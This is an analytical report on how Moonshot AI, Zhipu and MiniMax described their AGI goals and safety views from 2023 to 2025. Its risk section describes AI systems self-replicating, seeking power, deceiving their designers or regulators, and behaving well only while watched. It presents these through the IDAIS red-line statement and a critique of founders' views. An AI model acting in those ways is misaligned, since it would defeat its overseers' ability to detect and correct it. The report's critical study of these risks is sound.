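# How Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax presented their AGI missions and safety, 2023 to 2025

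## The three companies and the setting in which they spoke

Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhipu is the oldest, a 2019 spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. MiniMax started work around the beginning of 2022, and Moonshot in March 2023. All three give their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though each words the definition a little differently. Between 2023 and 2025 they released chatbots to the public and raised large sums from investors, while governments in China and abroad began asking AI developers for promises about safety.

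Journalists usually call the three companies "AI tigers". eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* uses the name for a small group of startups building language models to compete with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sources differ on how many companies belong to the group. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview with Moonshot's founder, the editors count four. Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter, also counts four (these three plus Baichuan Intelligence) and mentions "Six Little Dragons" as an alternative label that includes two more. Chang and Li (2025), writing for DIGITIMES Asia, use "AI Six".

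Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI research with income from shopping and games, but an AI tiger such as Zhipu has no such business. In 2024 Zhipu took in RMB312 million in revenue, spent about seven times that on research and development, and lost nearly RMB3 billion. A company in that position needs investors who believe in something that does not exist yet, so its talk about AGI is partly a pitch. The talk can still be sincere, but this is a reason to check it against what the company did.

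### Zhipu

Chang and Li date Zhipu's establishment to 11 June 2019. The company grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Its scientific founder is Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who had earlier built AMiner, a search platform for academic research, and who became Zhipu's chief scientist. In a January 2026 talk, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tang recalled that in 2019 the lab was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and in neural networks that learn from such links. The lab paused both and moved everyone to large models. The chief executive is Zhang Peng, the subject of Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. According to Chang and Li, Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, effectively control the company.

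Zhipu's models are called GLM. The company introduced the underlying training framework in 2021, and in 2022 it released GLM-130B with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter the trained parameters. GLM-4.5, its flagship model of July 2025, also had open weights.

Zhipu's customers are mostly institutions, more than 8,000 of them by mid-2025. About 84% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, which appeals to organisations that want to keep their data on site. ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on serving state customers. The state is also an investor. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures 140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports a $140 million investment from funds owned by the Shanghai government. One would expect such a company to keep close to official language when it talks about safety.

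### MiniMax

MiniMax's founding date is less clear. The company gives 2022, and its work began that January, but its holding company dates from June 2021 and its Shanghai research subsidiary from November 2021. Turing Post reports that MiniMax registered in Shanghai in December 2021. "Around the start of 2022" is precise enough for this report.

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, which lists him as chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He had spent more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, and had risen to vice president. Yun Yeyi, another SenseTime manager, joined at the start and is described as a co-founder in some accounts. According to Turing Post, the early investor meetings were painful, and some investors called Yan a fraud when he proposed building consumer products from scratch and working towards AGI.

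miHoYo, the studio behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, was an early investor in MiniMax. Alibaba later became an outside shareholder with about 15%, and Tencent took roughly 3%. MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion in seven rounds from December 2021 to August 2025, and its valuation rose from $200 million to $4.2 billion.

MiniMax sells mainly to consumers. In June 2023 it launched Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and that September it launched a second entertainment app, Xingye. It released Hailuo, a video generator, in August 2024. Its text models stayed closed until January 2025, when it released one with open weights. By January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*, MiniMax had served more than 212 million users with a staff of 385, and over 70% of its revenue came from outside China.

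As a consumer company, MiniMax faces different everyday problems from Zhipu. Talkie disappeared from the American App Store for a time in late 2024, and Disney and Universal sued MiniMax in September 2025 over material it had allegedly used to train Hailuo. Turing Post's profile covers both episodes. Neither has much to do with AGI, but a consumer company's lawyers have such problems in mind when they write about risk.

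### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He spent time at Google Brain and Meta AI, and worked on Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models. He is also first author of two widely cited papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL extended the context length of language models, which is the amount of text they can take into account at once.

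Long context then became the selling point of Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. In the February 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Yang described, as an example, a user giving the model fifty CVs to screen. Alibaba and Tencent hold stakes in both Moonshot and MiniMax.

Moonshot's paying customers are harder to identify. ChinaTalk describes it as the maker of a popular chatbot, while Turing Post says it has an "enterprise focus". Audited accounts would help settle the question. Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish theirs when they listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, but Moonshot had reportedly turned down a listing in favour of more private funding. Much of what outsiders know about its thinking therefore comes from Yang himself.

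### Two terms the founders take for granted

Yan and Yang both cite the scaling law to explain why they thought AGI was within reach. The law is the observed pattern that a model improves predictably as its makers increase the computing power, the data and the number of parameters (the values that training sets). Yan encountered it in 2014 while working on speech recognition as a summer intern at Baidu. According to Turing Post, adding graphics chips and recordings lowered the error rate smoothly and predictably.

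For language models, researchers plot the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In its simplest form the law is a power law, with loss proportional to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computing and a is a small positive number. With a = 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 11%. The gains are expensive, but a company can forecast them before it spends the money, which appeals strongly to investors.

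In 2024 Yang argued that after seventy or eighty years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law". He estimated that the best models of the day had been trained with 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and he was fairly confident that Moonshot would reach the upper figure within a year. Someone who holds this view will tend to see AGI as a problem of resources. Yang added conditions, mainly that the model's design must be worth scaling and that the data must not run out.

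The other term, alignment, is more ambiguous. In the literature on AI safety, it means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Engineers also use it for the later stage of training, in which a model that predicts text learns to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Yang used it this way when he divided training data into "pre-training" data and the more costly "alignment" data. The two senses overlap, since both concern getting a model to do what people want, but a founder who mentions alignment may only be describing how the company makes its chatbot useful.

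### *Anquan*, and what a Chinese chatbot must pass

The Chinese word for "safety" is similarly hard to translate. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to make a distinction that the Chinese writer need not make. English speakers normally use "safety" when a system might do harm by accident or of its own accord, and "security" for defences against hackers, spies or threats to the state.

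Official translators have used both "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, gives the example of the Communist Party's Third Plenum in July 2024. In the official English text, the plenum called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI, whereas translators of some earlier documents had written "security". The plenum grouped the subject with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, which suggests a broad reading of the word.

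The law gives *anquan* a third, very practical meaning. Under interim measures of July 2023, a developer that offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must register it with the government. Concordia AI describes a procedure that amounts to something like a licence:

- The developer carries out an *anquan* assessment, testing the model against a bank of questions.
- China's internet regulators get access to the model before release and check its performance themselves.
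- Both the provincial office and the national one must approve before the registration goes through.

The questions follow a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. They deal mostly with content: material that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and commercial violations. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

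The same TC260 document also refers to "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication, and in September 2024 the committee published a framework that discusses misuse in biology and hacking as well as loss of human control. But the framework is not a formal standard, and the test a company must pass to open its chatbot to the public still largely concerns what the chatbot will write.

On a Chinese company's page, the word "safety" could mean that the model has cleared registration. It could also mean that a bank can install the model without leaking its customers' records, and such installations are a large part of Zhipu's business. Or it could mean that the company has looked for ways in which a very capable model could cause a catastrophe, as a researcher in London or San Francisco would assume. Usually only the surrounding text shows which meaning is intended, and a short page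 may not have any.

### The evidence and its weak points

Company pages are the most direct record of a mission, but they give little detail, and a slogan of half a dozen words can fit almost any policy. Companies also rewrite their sites without notice, so a current page may differ from the 2023 version. Zhipu's record is further complicated by its names, since it trades abroad as Z.ai and is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas. In a March 2026 filing, Knowledge Atlas said that "enabling machines to think like humans" had been its sole objective since 2019. That may well be true, but a page from 2019 would be better evidence than the company's later account of its own past.

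Interviews contain far more, because a founder has to answer follow-up questions, but several people have usually transcribed, edited or translated them before they reach an English reader. After Tang and Yang both spoke at an event in January 2026, a Chinese influencer account released a transcript of about forty pages, and ChinaTalk cut the discussion by half and translated it. That version has only a short summary of Yang's talk. If a remark about safety is missing, an editor may have cut it. A founder's answers may also depend on the audience. When asked in 2024 whether an AI company should talk about AGI or about building a hugely popular app, Yang candidly answered that "the way a company tells its story depends on investors' mindsets", so his other answers may have been shaped for investors too.

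Listing prospectuses are worded more carefully, since a company that misleads investors can face legal consequences. They are the best source for dates, money and ownership, and where journalists disagree with them, as they do over when Hailuo launched, the prospectus is the safer source. But lawyers and bankers draft them to sell shares while limiting liability, so they present dangers as risks to the business, even when those dangers could also harm other people. The Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses also came at the very end of the period, and there is none for Moonshot.

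The remaining sources are signed pledges, and two matter here: one that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 and one from a Chinese industry alliance that December. A pledge has a date, a fixed text and a list of names, so it is fairly clear what each company agreed to. But every signatory gets the same wording, and a signature doesn't prove that a company did what it pledged. Concordia AI found the details of implementation unclear at the start of 2025. It also found that Chinese AI companies disclosed little about their internal safety practices, so it centered its review of them on public commitments and their leaders' stated views. Outsiders can't know whether a company that published nothing about dangerous capabilities tested for them.

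## What each company said AGI was for and how it would get there

### Moonshot

Yang made Moonshot's case in two long interviews in February 2024, when the company was about a year old and had around 80 employees. Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, ran the first on 21 February, and Tencent News the second on 29 February. In both, he talked about AGI mostly as a set of engineering problems, and was more specific about them than about what a finished AGI would do.

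In ChinaTalk's translation of the first interview, the stack has three layers. The bottom layer is the scaling law combined with next-token prediction, which means training a model to guess the next fragment of text. Every lab has this layer, and Yang attributed OpenAI's lead on it to four or five years of earlier investment. The middle layer consists of two unsolved problems, representation and data. A computer can express anything in 0s and 1s, but the language models of 2024, which could handle a book or even a video, struggled with a 3D world or the whole contents of a hard drive. On data, Yang compared a model to a black box with a power cable and a data cable. Because the supply of human data is limited, the next generation would have to unplug the data cable and keep producing intelligence for as long as it had electricity. The top layer is what users notice: long context, multi-step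 planning, and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Yang expected companies to differ most in this layer and saw an opening there for a startup.

Moonshot began with long context. Yang told Tencent News that he had settled on it as soon as the company was founded, and when Kimi came out in October 2023 it could read 200,000 Chinese characters at once. He thought of a large model as a new kind of computer, and computers have always needed more memory. He also thought that a model that could hold its entire history with a user would become personal without retraining. He based his focus on context partly on the field's history, arguing that each advance had really been an increase in context, from about 5 words for word2vec, a method from 2013, to about 20 for recurrent networks, several thousand for transformers (the design behind today's chatbots) and a few hundred thousand by 2024.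 He said that today's problems would no longer be problems once context reached a billion.

A billion was still several thousand times more than Kimi could handle, and the claim suited a company selling long context. A bigger window doesn't obviously help a model that reasons badly about what it has read. Yang partly conceded this in February, when he said that accuracy at a given length mattered as well as length. By November 2024, at the launch of the mathematical model k0-math, he was saying that reasoning sets the upper limit on what AI can do.

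After long context, Yang wanted to build a single model of the world that covered text, images and video, and then AI that keeps improving without new human data. He expected the two together to take two to three years, possibly less. He told Tencent News that in three years there would be "some degree of AGI", able to do many of the things people were then doing, perhaps better. That puts the forecast in early 2027, but it would be hard to prove wrong because "some degree" sets no threshold. When asked nine months later how far off AGI was, he said the field was still in its early stages.

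By then he also had a more concrete plan for the data shortage. He thought ordinary pre-training had perhaps half a generation or one generation left, and that labs would then scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. People might label 100 examples, and the AI would do the rest of the thinking. Yang still called this scaling and remained confident in the scaling law.

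When Overseas Unicorn asked Moonshot's Yang Zhilin how AGI would affect society, the only effect he felt fairly sure of was higher productivity. He said a piece of software that now holds the intelligence of 1,000 programmers might one day hold that of a million. He also speculated that fewer people would work for money and that more of life might move into virtual spaces. He told Tencent News that AGI could take civilisation to its next stage, and that he most wanted to know its upper limit. In January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he argued that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. This is a reason to pursue AGI, but it gives little idea of what he would do with it.

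Yang hoped to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because he thought a company indifferent to commercial value would struggle to make a great product. AGI and products, he said, "are both goals in themselves". He expected AGI to earn money by charging for each task, much as an outsourcing firm does, with some help from advertising. In a later profile, AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, published after the release of Kimi K2 in 2025, he describes his team as stubborn AGI purists who put the future ahead of the product or short-term profit. If both accounts are accurate, he had moved toward the idealist side by then.

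The image of the power cable later became something close to a mission statement. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2026, Yang said that building large models is in essence turning more energy into intelligence, 李 (2026) reported in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He added that scaling is more than brute force, because the efficiency of that conversion is what matters. He wanted to get more out of each piece of data, handle long tasks at lower cost, and have hundreds of agents work in parallel. He also predicted that AI would soon lead AI research, inventing its own training tasks and even new network designs. These 2026 remarks recognisably continue the thinking of February 2024.

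### Zhipu

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, gave the most explicit account of what AGI means in a conversation with Fang Sanwen, chairman of the investment site Xueqiu. Geopolitechs' translation is undated, but Zhang discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, so the conversation took place in 2025 or later. He said that AGI has no authoritative definition and that people could probably reach it if they defined it sensibly. He then described a definition in the spirit of Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by what it does. Under this definition, AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across various abilities.

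The definition appeals to engineers because they can list the abilities, measure how far the model falls short on each, and plan the research accordingly. But "average human level" doesn't specify which abilities count or whether a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. A model may, for example, beat nearly everyone at mathematics and lose to a child at some simple task. Zhang also introduced the definition as "one view", shortly after saying that Zhipu had a definition of its own, so calling it the company's official test would be too strong. A company that writes its own definition also has some freedom to decide when it has achieved AGI.

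Zhang said AGI had been the goal from Zhipu's first day. In a January 2026 talk translated by ChinaTalk, Tang Jie, the scientific founder, said more modestly that the group began asking in 2019 whether machines could think like humans, "even just a little bit". The two men also differ slightly on when the route to AGI became clear. Tang places the lab's switch to large models in 2019, while Zhang says GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, convinced them that a new paradigm might have arrived. GPT-3 could take a sentence as it was, without first having to identify its structure, nouns and verbs as older language systems did. The ambition probably came first, with confidence in large models growing over a year or so.

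Tang's own picture of the route follows the way a person learns. A child first reads and memorises, which corresponds to training a model on a huge amount of text, and then learns to reason and do mathematics. In January 2026 he listed what he thought models still lacked:

- Sensory integration, meaning the ability to combine sight, sound and touch into one perception.
- Memory and continuous learning. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang added a fourth level, the written record that humanity keeps.
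- Reflection and self-awareness, starting with a model that can explain why it produced what it did. He thought consciousness might come one day, and acknowledged that colleagues disagreed.

The analogy with childhood helps to explain the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that machines must follow that order. Tang moved away from the analogy when he turned to superintelligence, which he expected to come from things computers already do better than people: storing and computing, writing programs, and searching. He was more convincing about work. Once a model can finish long tasks inside a phone or computer, he said, it will have an occupation and will be "able to help us get things done". That is about as close as either man came to saying what AGI is for. Zhipu's phrase "making machines think like humans" describes what the company wants to build, but not how it would be used.

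Zhipu adopted Z.ai as its international name in 2025 but kept Zhipu (智谱) as its Chinese name and GLM as the name of its models. Its mission seems to have stayed the same, since in January 2026 Tang was still talking about machines that think like humans, and the company used almost the same words in its filing that March.

In a July 2026 letter to staff, Tang set out a plan for AGI research that he called "Touch High", TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports. The letter commits Zhipu for two years to long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, full self-training and safety governance, according to *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had placed HK$31.4 billion of new shares, and it planned to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. By then Tang's route looked much like Yang's,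 because self-training is another name for unplugging the data cable.

### MiniMax

MiniMax waited two and a half years before presenting a mission to the public, at a partner day in 2024. Its slogan was "Intelligence with Everyone", and its stated goal was 3 billion interactions with the world every day. MiniMax called this "the most efficient and the only way to realize AGI". But according to the same announcement, the company had already reached 3 billion a day.

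Another number in the announcement looks wrong. MiniMax said its models processed 300 trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Divided by 3 billion interactions, that comes to 100,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. Yan said a year later that a chatbot conversation in 2024 might have used a few thousand. A translation error is the most likely explanation, and the figure isn't a reliable measure of MiniMax's size.

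MiniMax's more important claim was that billions of daily chats with users were the "only" way to a system that can do most intellectual work. It argued briefly that users are diverse and creative, that their participation and feedback lead to better intelligence, and that they often help the company more than its technology helps them. Feedback plausibly improves a product, but it is much less clear that these chats, many of them with the fictional characters on Talkie, are the only way to such a system. Yang had given a better version of the argument in February 2024, along with its main weakness. He expected user data to eventually become the main source of progress, but said that data from users of an old base model loses much of its value when a lab trains a new one. He thought larger base models still mattered far more for text.

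Yan gave the fuller statement in "Everyone's AI", a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in late July 2025. In the transcript that MiniMax (2025) published, he described AI as a multiplier of human ability and gave mostly creative or practical examples. He said Hailuo users had made more than 300 million videos in six months. A video of Labubu, a popular toy character, could once take two months to make, but now someone could make one in a day. Other users had deciphered ancient scripts or designed a space telescope. Of the three companies' leaders, Yan said the most about what ordinary people might do with AI, although nearly all his examples were things people could already do in 2025.

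Yan's account of the route had changed somewhat since the partner day. Users still had a role, but he now attributed much of the progress to the models themselves. He said AI supported or generated over 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and better models helped the company build the next ones. People who used to label data by supplying answers were now teaching models how to think. He also reported strong results from reinforcement learning in software tools and sandbox games, where the goal is clear and the model can interact with its surroundings, and he saw no limit in sight. The speech doesn't refute the 2024 claim that mass use was the only way, but the attention he gave to other ways suggests that the company did not hold that view by then.

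An AI for everyone has to be cheap, so Yan also addressed cost. The cost of running a leading model had fallen tenfold in a year, and he thought it might fall tenfold again within two years. He didn't expect the cost of training a single model to rise much, because a model that grows too large becomes too slow for people to use. He still expected total demand for computing to grow, because an agent can use millions of tokens on one job.

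MiniMax's CEO was confident about AGI, though the English versions of his speech differ slightly. In MiniMax's transcript, he says AGI will become a reality and "must serve the many, not the few", a demand which implies that things could turn out otherwise and that somebody has to act. In TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025), he predicts that AGI "will serve the broader public". The company's own transcript is probably the better guide to what it wanted foreigners to hear.

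### Are users the means or the purpose?

Yang told Tencent News that "application" was the wrong word for a product like Kimi, because the product was both a means of reaching AGI and the reason for reaching it. MiniMax emphasized the means more in 2024, when it described users at the partner day as the source of better intelligence, and the purpose more in 2025, when it described them in the keynote as the people AGI must serve. These positions are compatible, and they also suit companies with consumer apps, which have to explain why a research effort needs a chatbot or a video generator. Yang said in 2024 that Moonshot had chosen consumers over business customers from the first day.

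Zhipu's leaders put much less weight on users. Zhang did say that AI should ultimately serve people, and Tang described users who asked GLM-4.5 to program a version of *Plants vs. Zombies* and got a game full of bugs. Those users exposed a weakness, but the improvement came after the team collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them. Zhipu would also have found it harder to build a mission on constant user feedback because it had customers who installed its models on their own machines.

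### Who should have it?

In November 2024 Yang said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. He was answering a question about competition with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, so he may partly have been politely declining to discuss a rival. The answer does fit some of what he had said in February, when he described AGI as something a company creates together with all its users and predicted that in fifty years it would be a commodity like electricity. But he also expected the most successful AGI company to be bigger than any existing company, and he didn't discuss who would control it in the decades before AGI became a commodity, which is a reasonable concern. By January 2026 he had dropped the comparison with electricity, at least for the next models, saying that one model's output can't simply replace another's.

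MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, went further in words, saying in his July 2025 keynote that if AGI comes, "it won't come from one company alone", and that it "should belong to all of us". He argued that nobody would monopolise AI because companies train their models towards different goals, such as reliability or emotional intelligence. He added that advanced products increasingly combine several specialised models and that open-source models were catching up. These are reasons to expect several suppliers, but several companies could share the market without the public owning any of it. Yan proposed no mechanism for making AGI belong to everyone, such as public shares or a say in how companies use the technology. His practical suggestion was low prices and wide access.

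Zhang told Fang that building general models is so expensive that the number of companies must shrink, but he didn't expect it to shrink to one while the technology was still changing quickly. He thought a single winner would become more likely once innovation slowed. If he is right, Yan's three forces could hold for some years and then weaken around the time AGI matures.

### Closed models and open weights

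Yang's position on openness changed the most. In February 2024 he told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and would probably remain so. Ordinary open-source software improves because thousands of volunteers contribute, he argued, but few volunteers can afford the computing needed to check whether a change to a large model works, so talent and money would concentrate around closed models. He said a company with a leading model would most likely be foolish to give it away, and that the companies releasing open models would be laggards or would be using small models to disrupt the market.

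In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with open weights. By Yang's own reasoning, this is what companies do when they are behind, which may partly explain the release. DeepSeek's open release of R1 that January, which Zhang said had a huge impact on the market, may also have contributed. In March 2026 Yang publicly gave a more idealistic reason, saying Moonshot was opening its designs and training tools so that developers everywhere could explore the limits of intelligence faster.

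The explanation that companies give models away because they are behind became harder to sustain in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. Moonshot was therefore giving away a model that led in at least one area, which Yang had called unreasonable two years earlier. It kept a short head start with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot sold access first and promised the weights by 4 November 2026, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models.

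Zhipu had already released an open large model in 2022. In January 2026, Tang said that because most American models were closed, Chinese successes with open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might in fact be widening. MiniMax released an open text model in January 2025. In the keynote six months later, Yan praised open source as a force against monopoly but didn't mention that release, and he acknowledged that closed models might still perform best.

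## What the founders and company documents said about risk and safety

A company cannot recall a model once it has released the weights, so it matters what the leaders of Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax thought could go wrong. Apart from the pledges their companies signed, they said fairly little about the risks, and much of that was in answer to interviewers' questions. Zhipu is a partial exception, because two of its leaders signed statements by groups of scientists that expressed far more alarm than either man did in interviews.

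### Moonshot: alignment as a data problem

Yang Zhilin made his main remark on alignment in a February 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn. The interviewers asked what he thought of Anthropic's repeated emphasis on interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it gives. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yang replied that interpretability is fundamentally about trust. He said that if a model never made things up, or did so extremely rarely, nobody would need an explanation, because everything it said would be correct. He added that scaling could deal with made-up answers, though perhaps not in the first stage of training. He also said that alignment has its own scaling law and "can be solved as long as the right data can be found".

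He had just been talking about made-up answers, so he may have meant only that the right data can stop them. That would be reasonable, because people can put known facts, such as the capital of China, into a training set, and a model that sees enough of them makes fewer mistakes.

The claim is much weaker when applied to alignment in general, because it equates alignment with accuracy. The usual worry in AI safety is about a capable system with the wrong goals. Such a system could be right about nearly everything, and its accuracy would only make it better at pursuing those goals. More data doesn't obviously help either, because a system that shares its makers' aims and one that behaves well only while they are watching could produce the same record of good behaviour.

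Yang called human preference data extremely limited but indispensable. He hoped models would generate alignment data themselves, perhaps cutting its cost by several orders of magnitude. He said this was relatively easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. Giving a model the right goals is one of those general problems. If a model with slightly wrong goals writes the training examples for its successor, it may pass those goals on.

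Yang's argument about interpretability also has a gap. If a model is right 999 times in 1,000, its users still can't tell which answer is wrong, and its developers can measure the error rate only on questions they can check. Explanations are most useful for questions that developers can't check. Yang did not dismiss interpretability altogether, since he counted chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a form of it.

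The following week, Tencent News asked Yang more directly about danger, raising the repeated calls for AI safety from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would grow. He called Hinton the opposite of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted that language models could learn how the real world works. Hinton's concern does imply that confidence, but Yang's answer treated a warning about danger as a prediction about capability. Yang already agreed with Hinton about capability, since he put the chance that the scaling law would stop working at about zero. He didn't say whether he thought such capability would be dangerous.

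The interviewer then asked Yang what he would do to protect humanity if he ended up running the world's leading AI company. He answered that it was too early to think about this, but that Moonshot was willing to work with different parts of society and add more safety measures to its models. Yet he predicted in the same interview that some degree of AGI would arrive within three years. When the interviewer asked what he would least like to see as AGI developed, he named nothing and said he was rather optimistic.

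He was more combative in the January 2026 talk in which he defended AGI as the upper bound of human civilisation. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he took that argument from a conversation with Kimi, along with the point that fear must not halt progress. Kimi is an odd source to cite, since Moonshot trained it. The argument also works only if the alternative to going ahead is giving up. Some people who worry about AGI do want a halt, but many ask for tests and conditions, and the argument doesn't address their position.

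### Zhipu: two signatures and a calmer tone

On 11 March 2024, eleven days after Tencent News published Yang's remark about Hinton, Hinton signed a statement in Beijing on the dangers of AI. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed it too. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and IDAIS lists Zhang among the signatories. The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens with a warning that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It then proposes five limits:

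- **Replication and improvement.** People must explicitly approve, and help, before a system can copy itself or make a better version. Building a new system of similar ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power or influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial losses or comparable harm.
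- **Deception.** No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size. They also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. For Zhipu, a third of its 2024 research and development spending would have been roughly RMB730 million, more than twice its revenue that year. Some signatories asked for less when they spoke for themselves. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supported at least 10 or 15%, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

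According to the newsletter, the signature is notable because Zhang Peng had not previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, but the statement is not binding and does not commit Zhipu to any concrete measure. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", but the five limits leave little doubt that the signatories had catastrophes in mind.

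The limit on self-improvement is directly relevant to what Zhipu is trying to build. In the conversation with Fang Sanwen that Geopolitechs translated, Zhang described five levels on the path to AGI: compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He placed current models around the middle of self-learning. Zhipu's 2026 research plan aims to go further, to full self-training. A lab can pursue this and respect the limit if people approve each step. But the limit concerns what a system is able to do without approval, and once Zhipu publishes a model's weights, it no longer decides who runs the model or what they approve.

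Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the next statement in the series, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly addresses governments. The signatories asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, a framework under which developers would give safety assurances, and independent research into checking them. IDAIS lists no signatories from Moonshot or MiniMax for either the Beijing or the Venice statement. People from other AI companies did sign, including ByteDance's head of research, who signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher, who signed the Venice one.

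In December 2024 Tang also co-authored a paper on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems aligned when they are more capable than the people supervising them. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses how people can ensure that such models remain safe, reliable and true to human values, and it describes superhuman models as if they already existed. Yang's answer about data left out this worry, but one of Zhipu's founders took it seriously enough to publish on it. The paper gives some support to Turing Post's description of Zhipu as a company that focuses on alignment research. But Tang is the last of five authors and is listed under his Tsinghua research group, with no mention of Zhipu, so the paper is better evidence of his interests as a professor than of a company programme.

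Zhang sounded much calmer when he talked to Fang, in 2025 or later. When Fang asked about people who fear for their jobs, Zhang said that humans had never lived alongside AI before and did not yet know how to do it harmoniously. He added that people had adapted to every earlier upheaval, so AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution. They did not discuss alignment or safeguards, perhaps partly because Fang was interviewing him for investors and asked mostly about history and business.

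Fang asked whether anyone in today's debates had gone beyond the nine objections to the idea of thinking machines that Alan Turing discussed in 1950, and Zhang said basically not. But Zhang had signed the Beijing statement, whose signatories worried that machines will become very capable and that people will then lose control of them. That worry is not on Turing's list. The closest objection is the one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible.

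He also acknowledged that nobody fully understands how these models work. He told Fang that AI researchers had once tried to write down every rule, but found it exhausting and ran into too many unsolved problems. They then turned to "black box" models, which they judged by their inputs and outputs. Zhang presented this as giving up some understanding in exchange for surprisingly good results. Judging a model only by its outputs makes the limit on deception hard to enforce, though, because those outputs may be misleading.

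In September 2025, when Zhipu released GLM-4.6, Reuters (2025) reported that Zhang considered superintelligence too vague a concept to date precisely. He thought it might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He may well be right, but a model that is superhuman only at breaking into computers could still cross one of the five lines.

By July 2026, safety was one of the four parts of Zhipu's "Touch High" plan, and Turing Post lists it last. Tang's memo to staff was not cautious in tone: "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The other three parts, long tasks, agents and self-training, all give models more independence, so safety research will have to keep pace with them.

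### MiniMax: monopoly and the companion app

Yan Junjie's July 2025 keynote has no passage on safety. The danger Yan discussed was monopoly, which he did not expect, partly because companies train their models towards different goals. The word "alignment" in MiniMax's transcript refers to these differing goals.

That is a real danger, and people who study AI risk worry about it too. But having many developers doesn't protect anyone against an accident or a badly aligned model. It could increase the risk, since each additional developer might make a mistake, and companies in close competition have less time for testing. Yan's speech doesn't address what would happen if one of the many models pursued a goal that its makers had not chosen.

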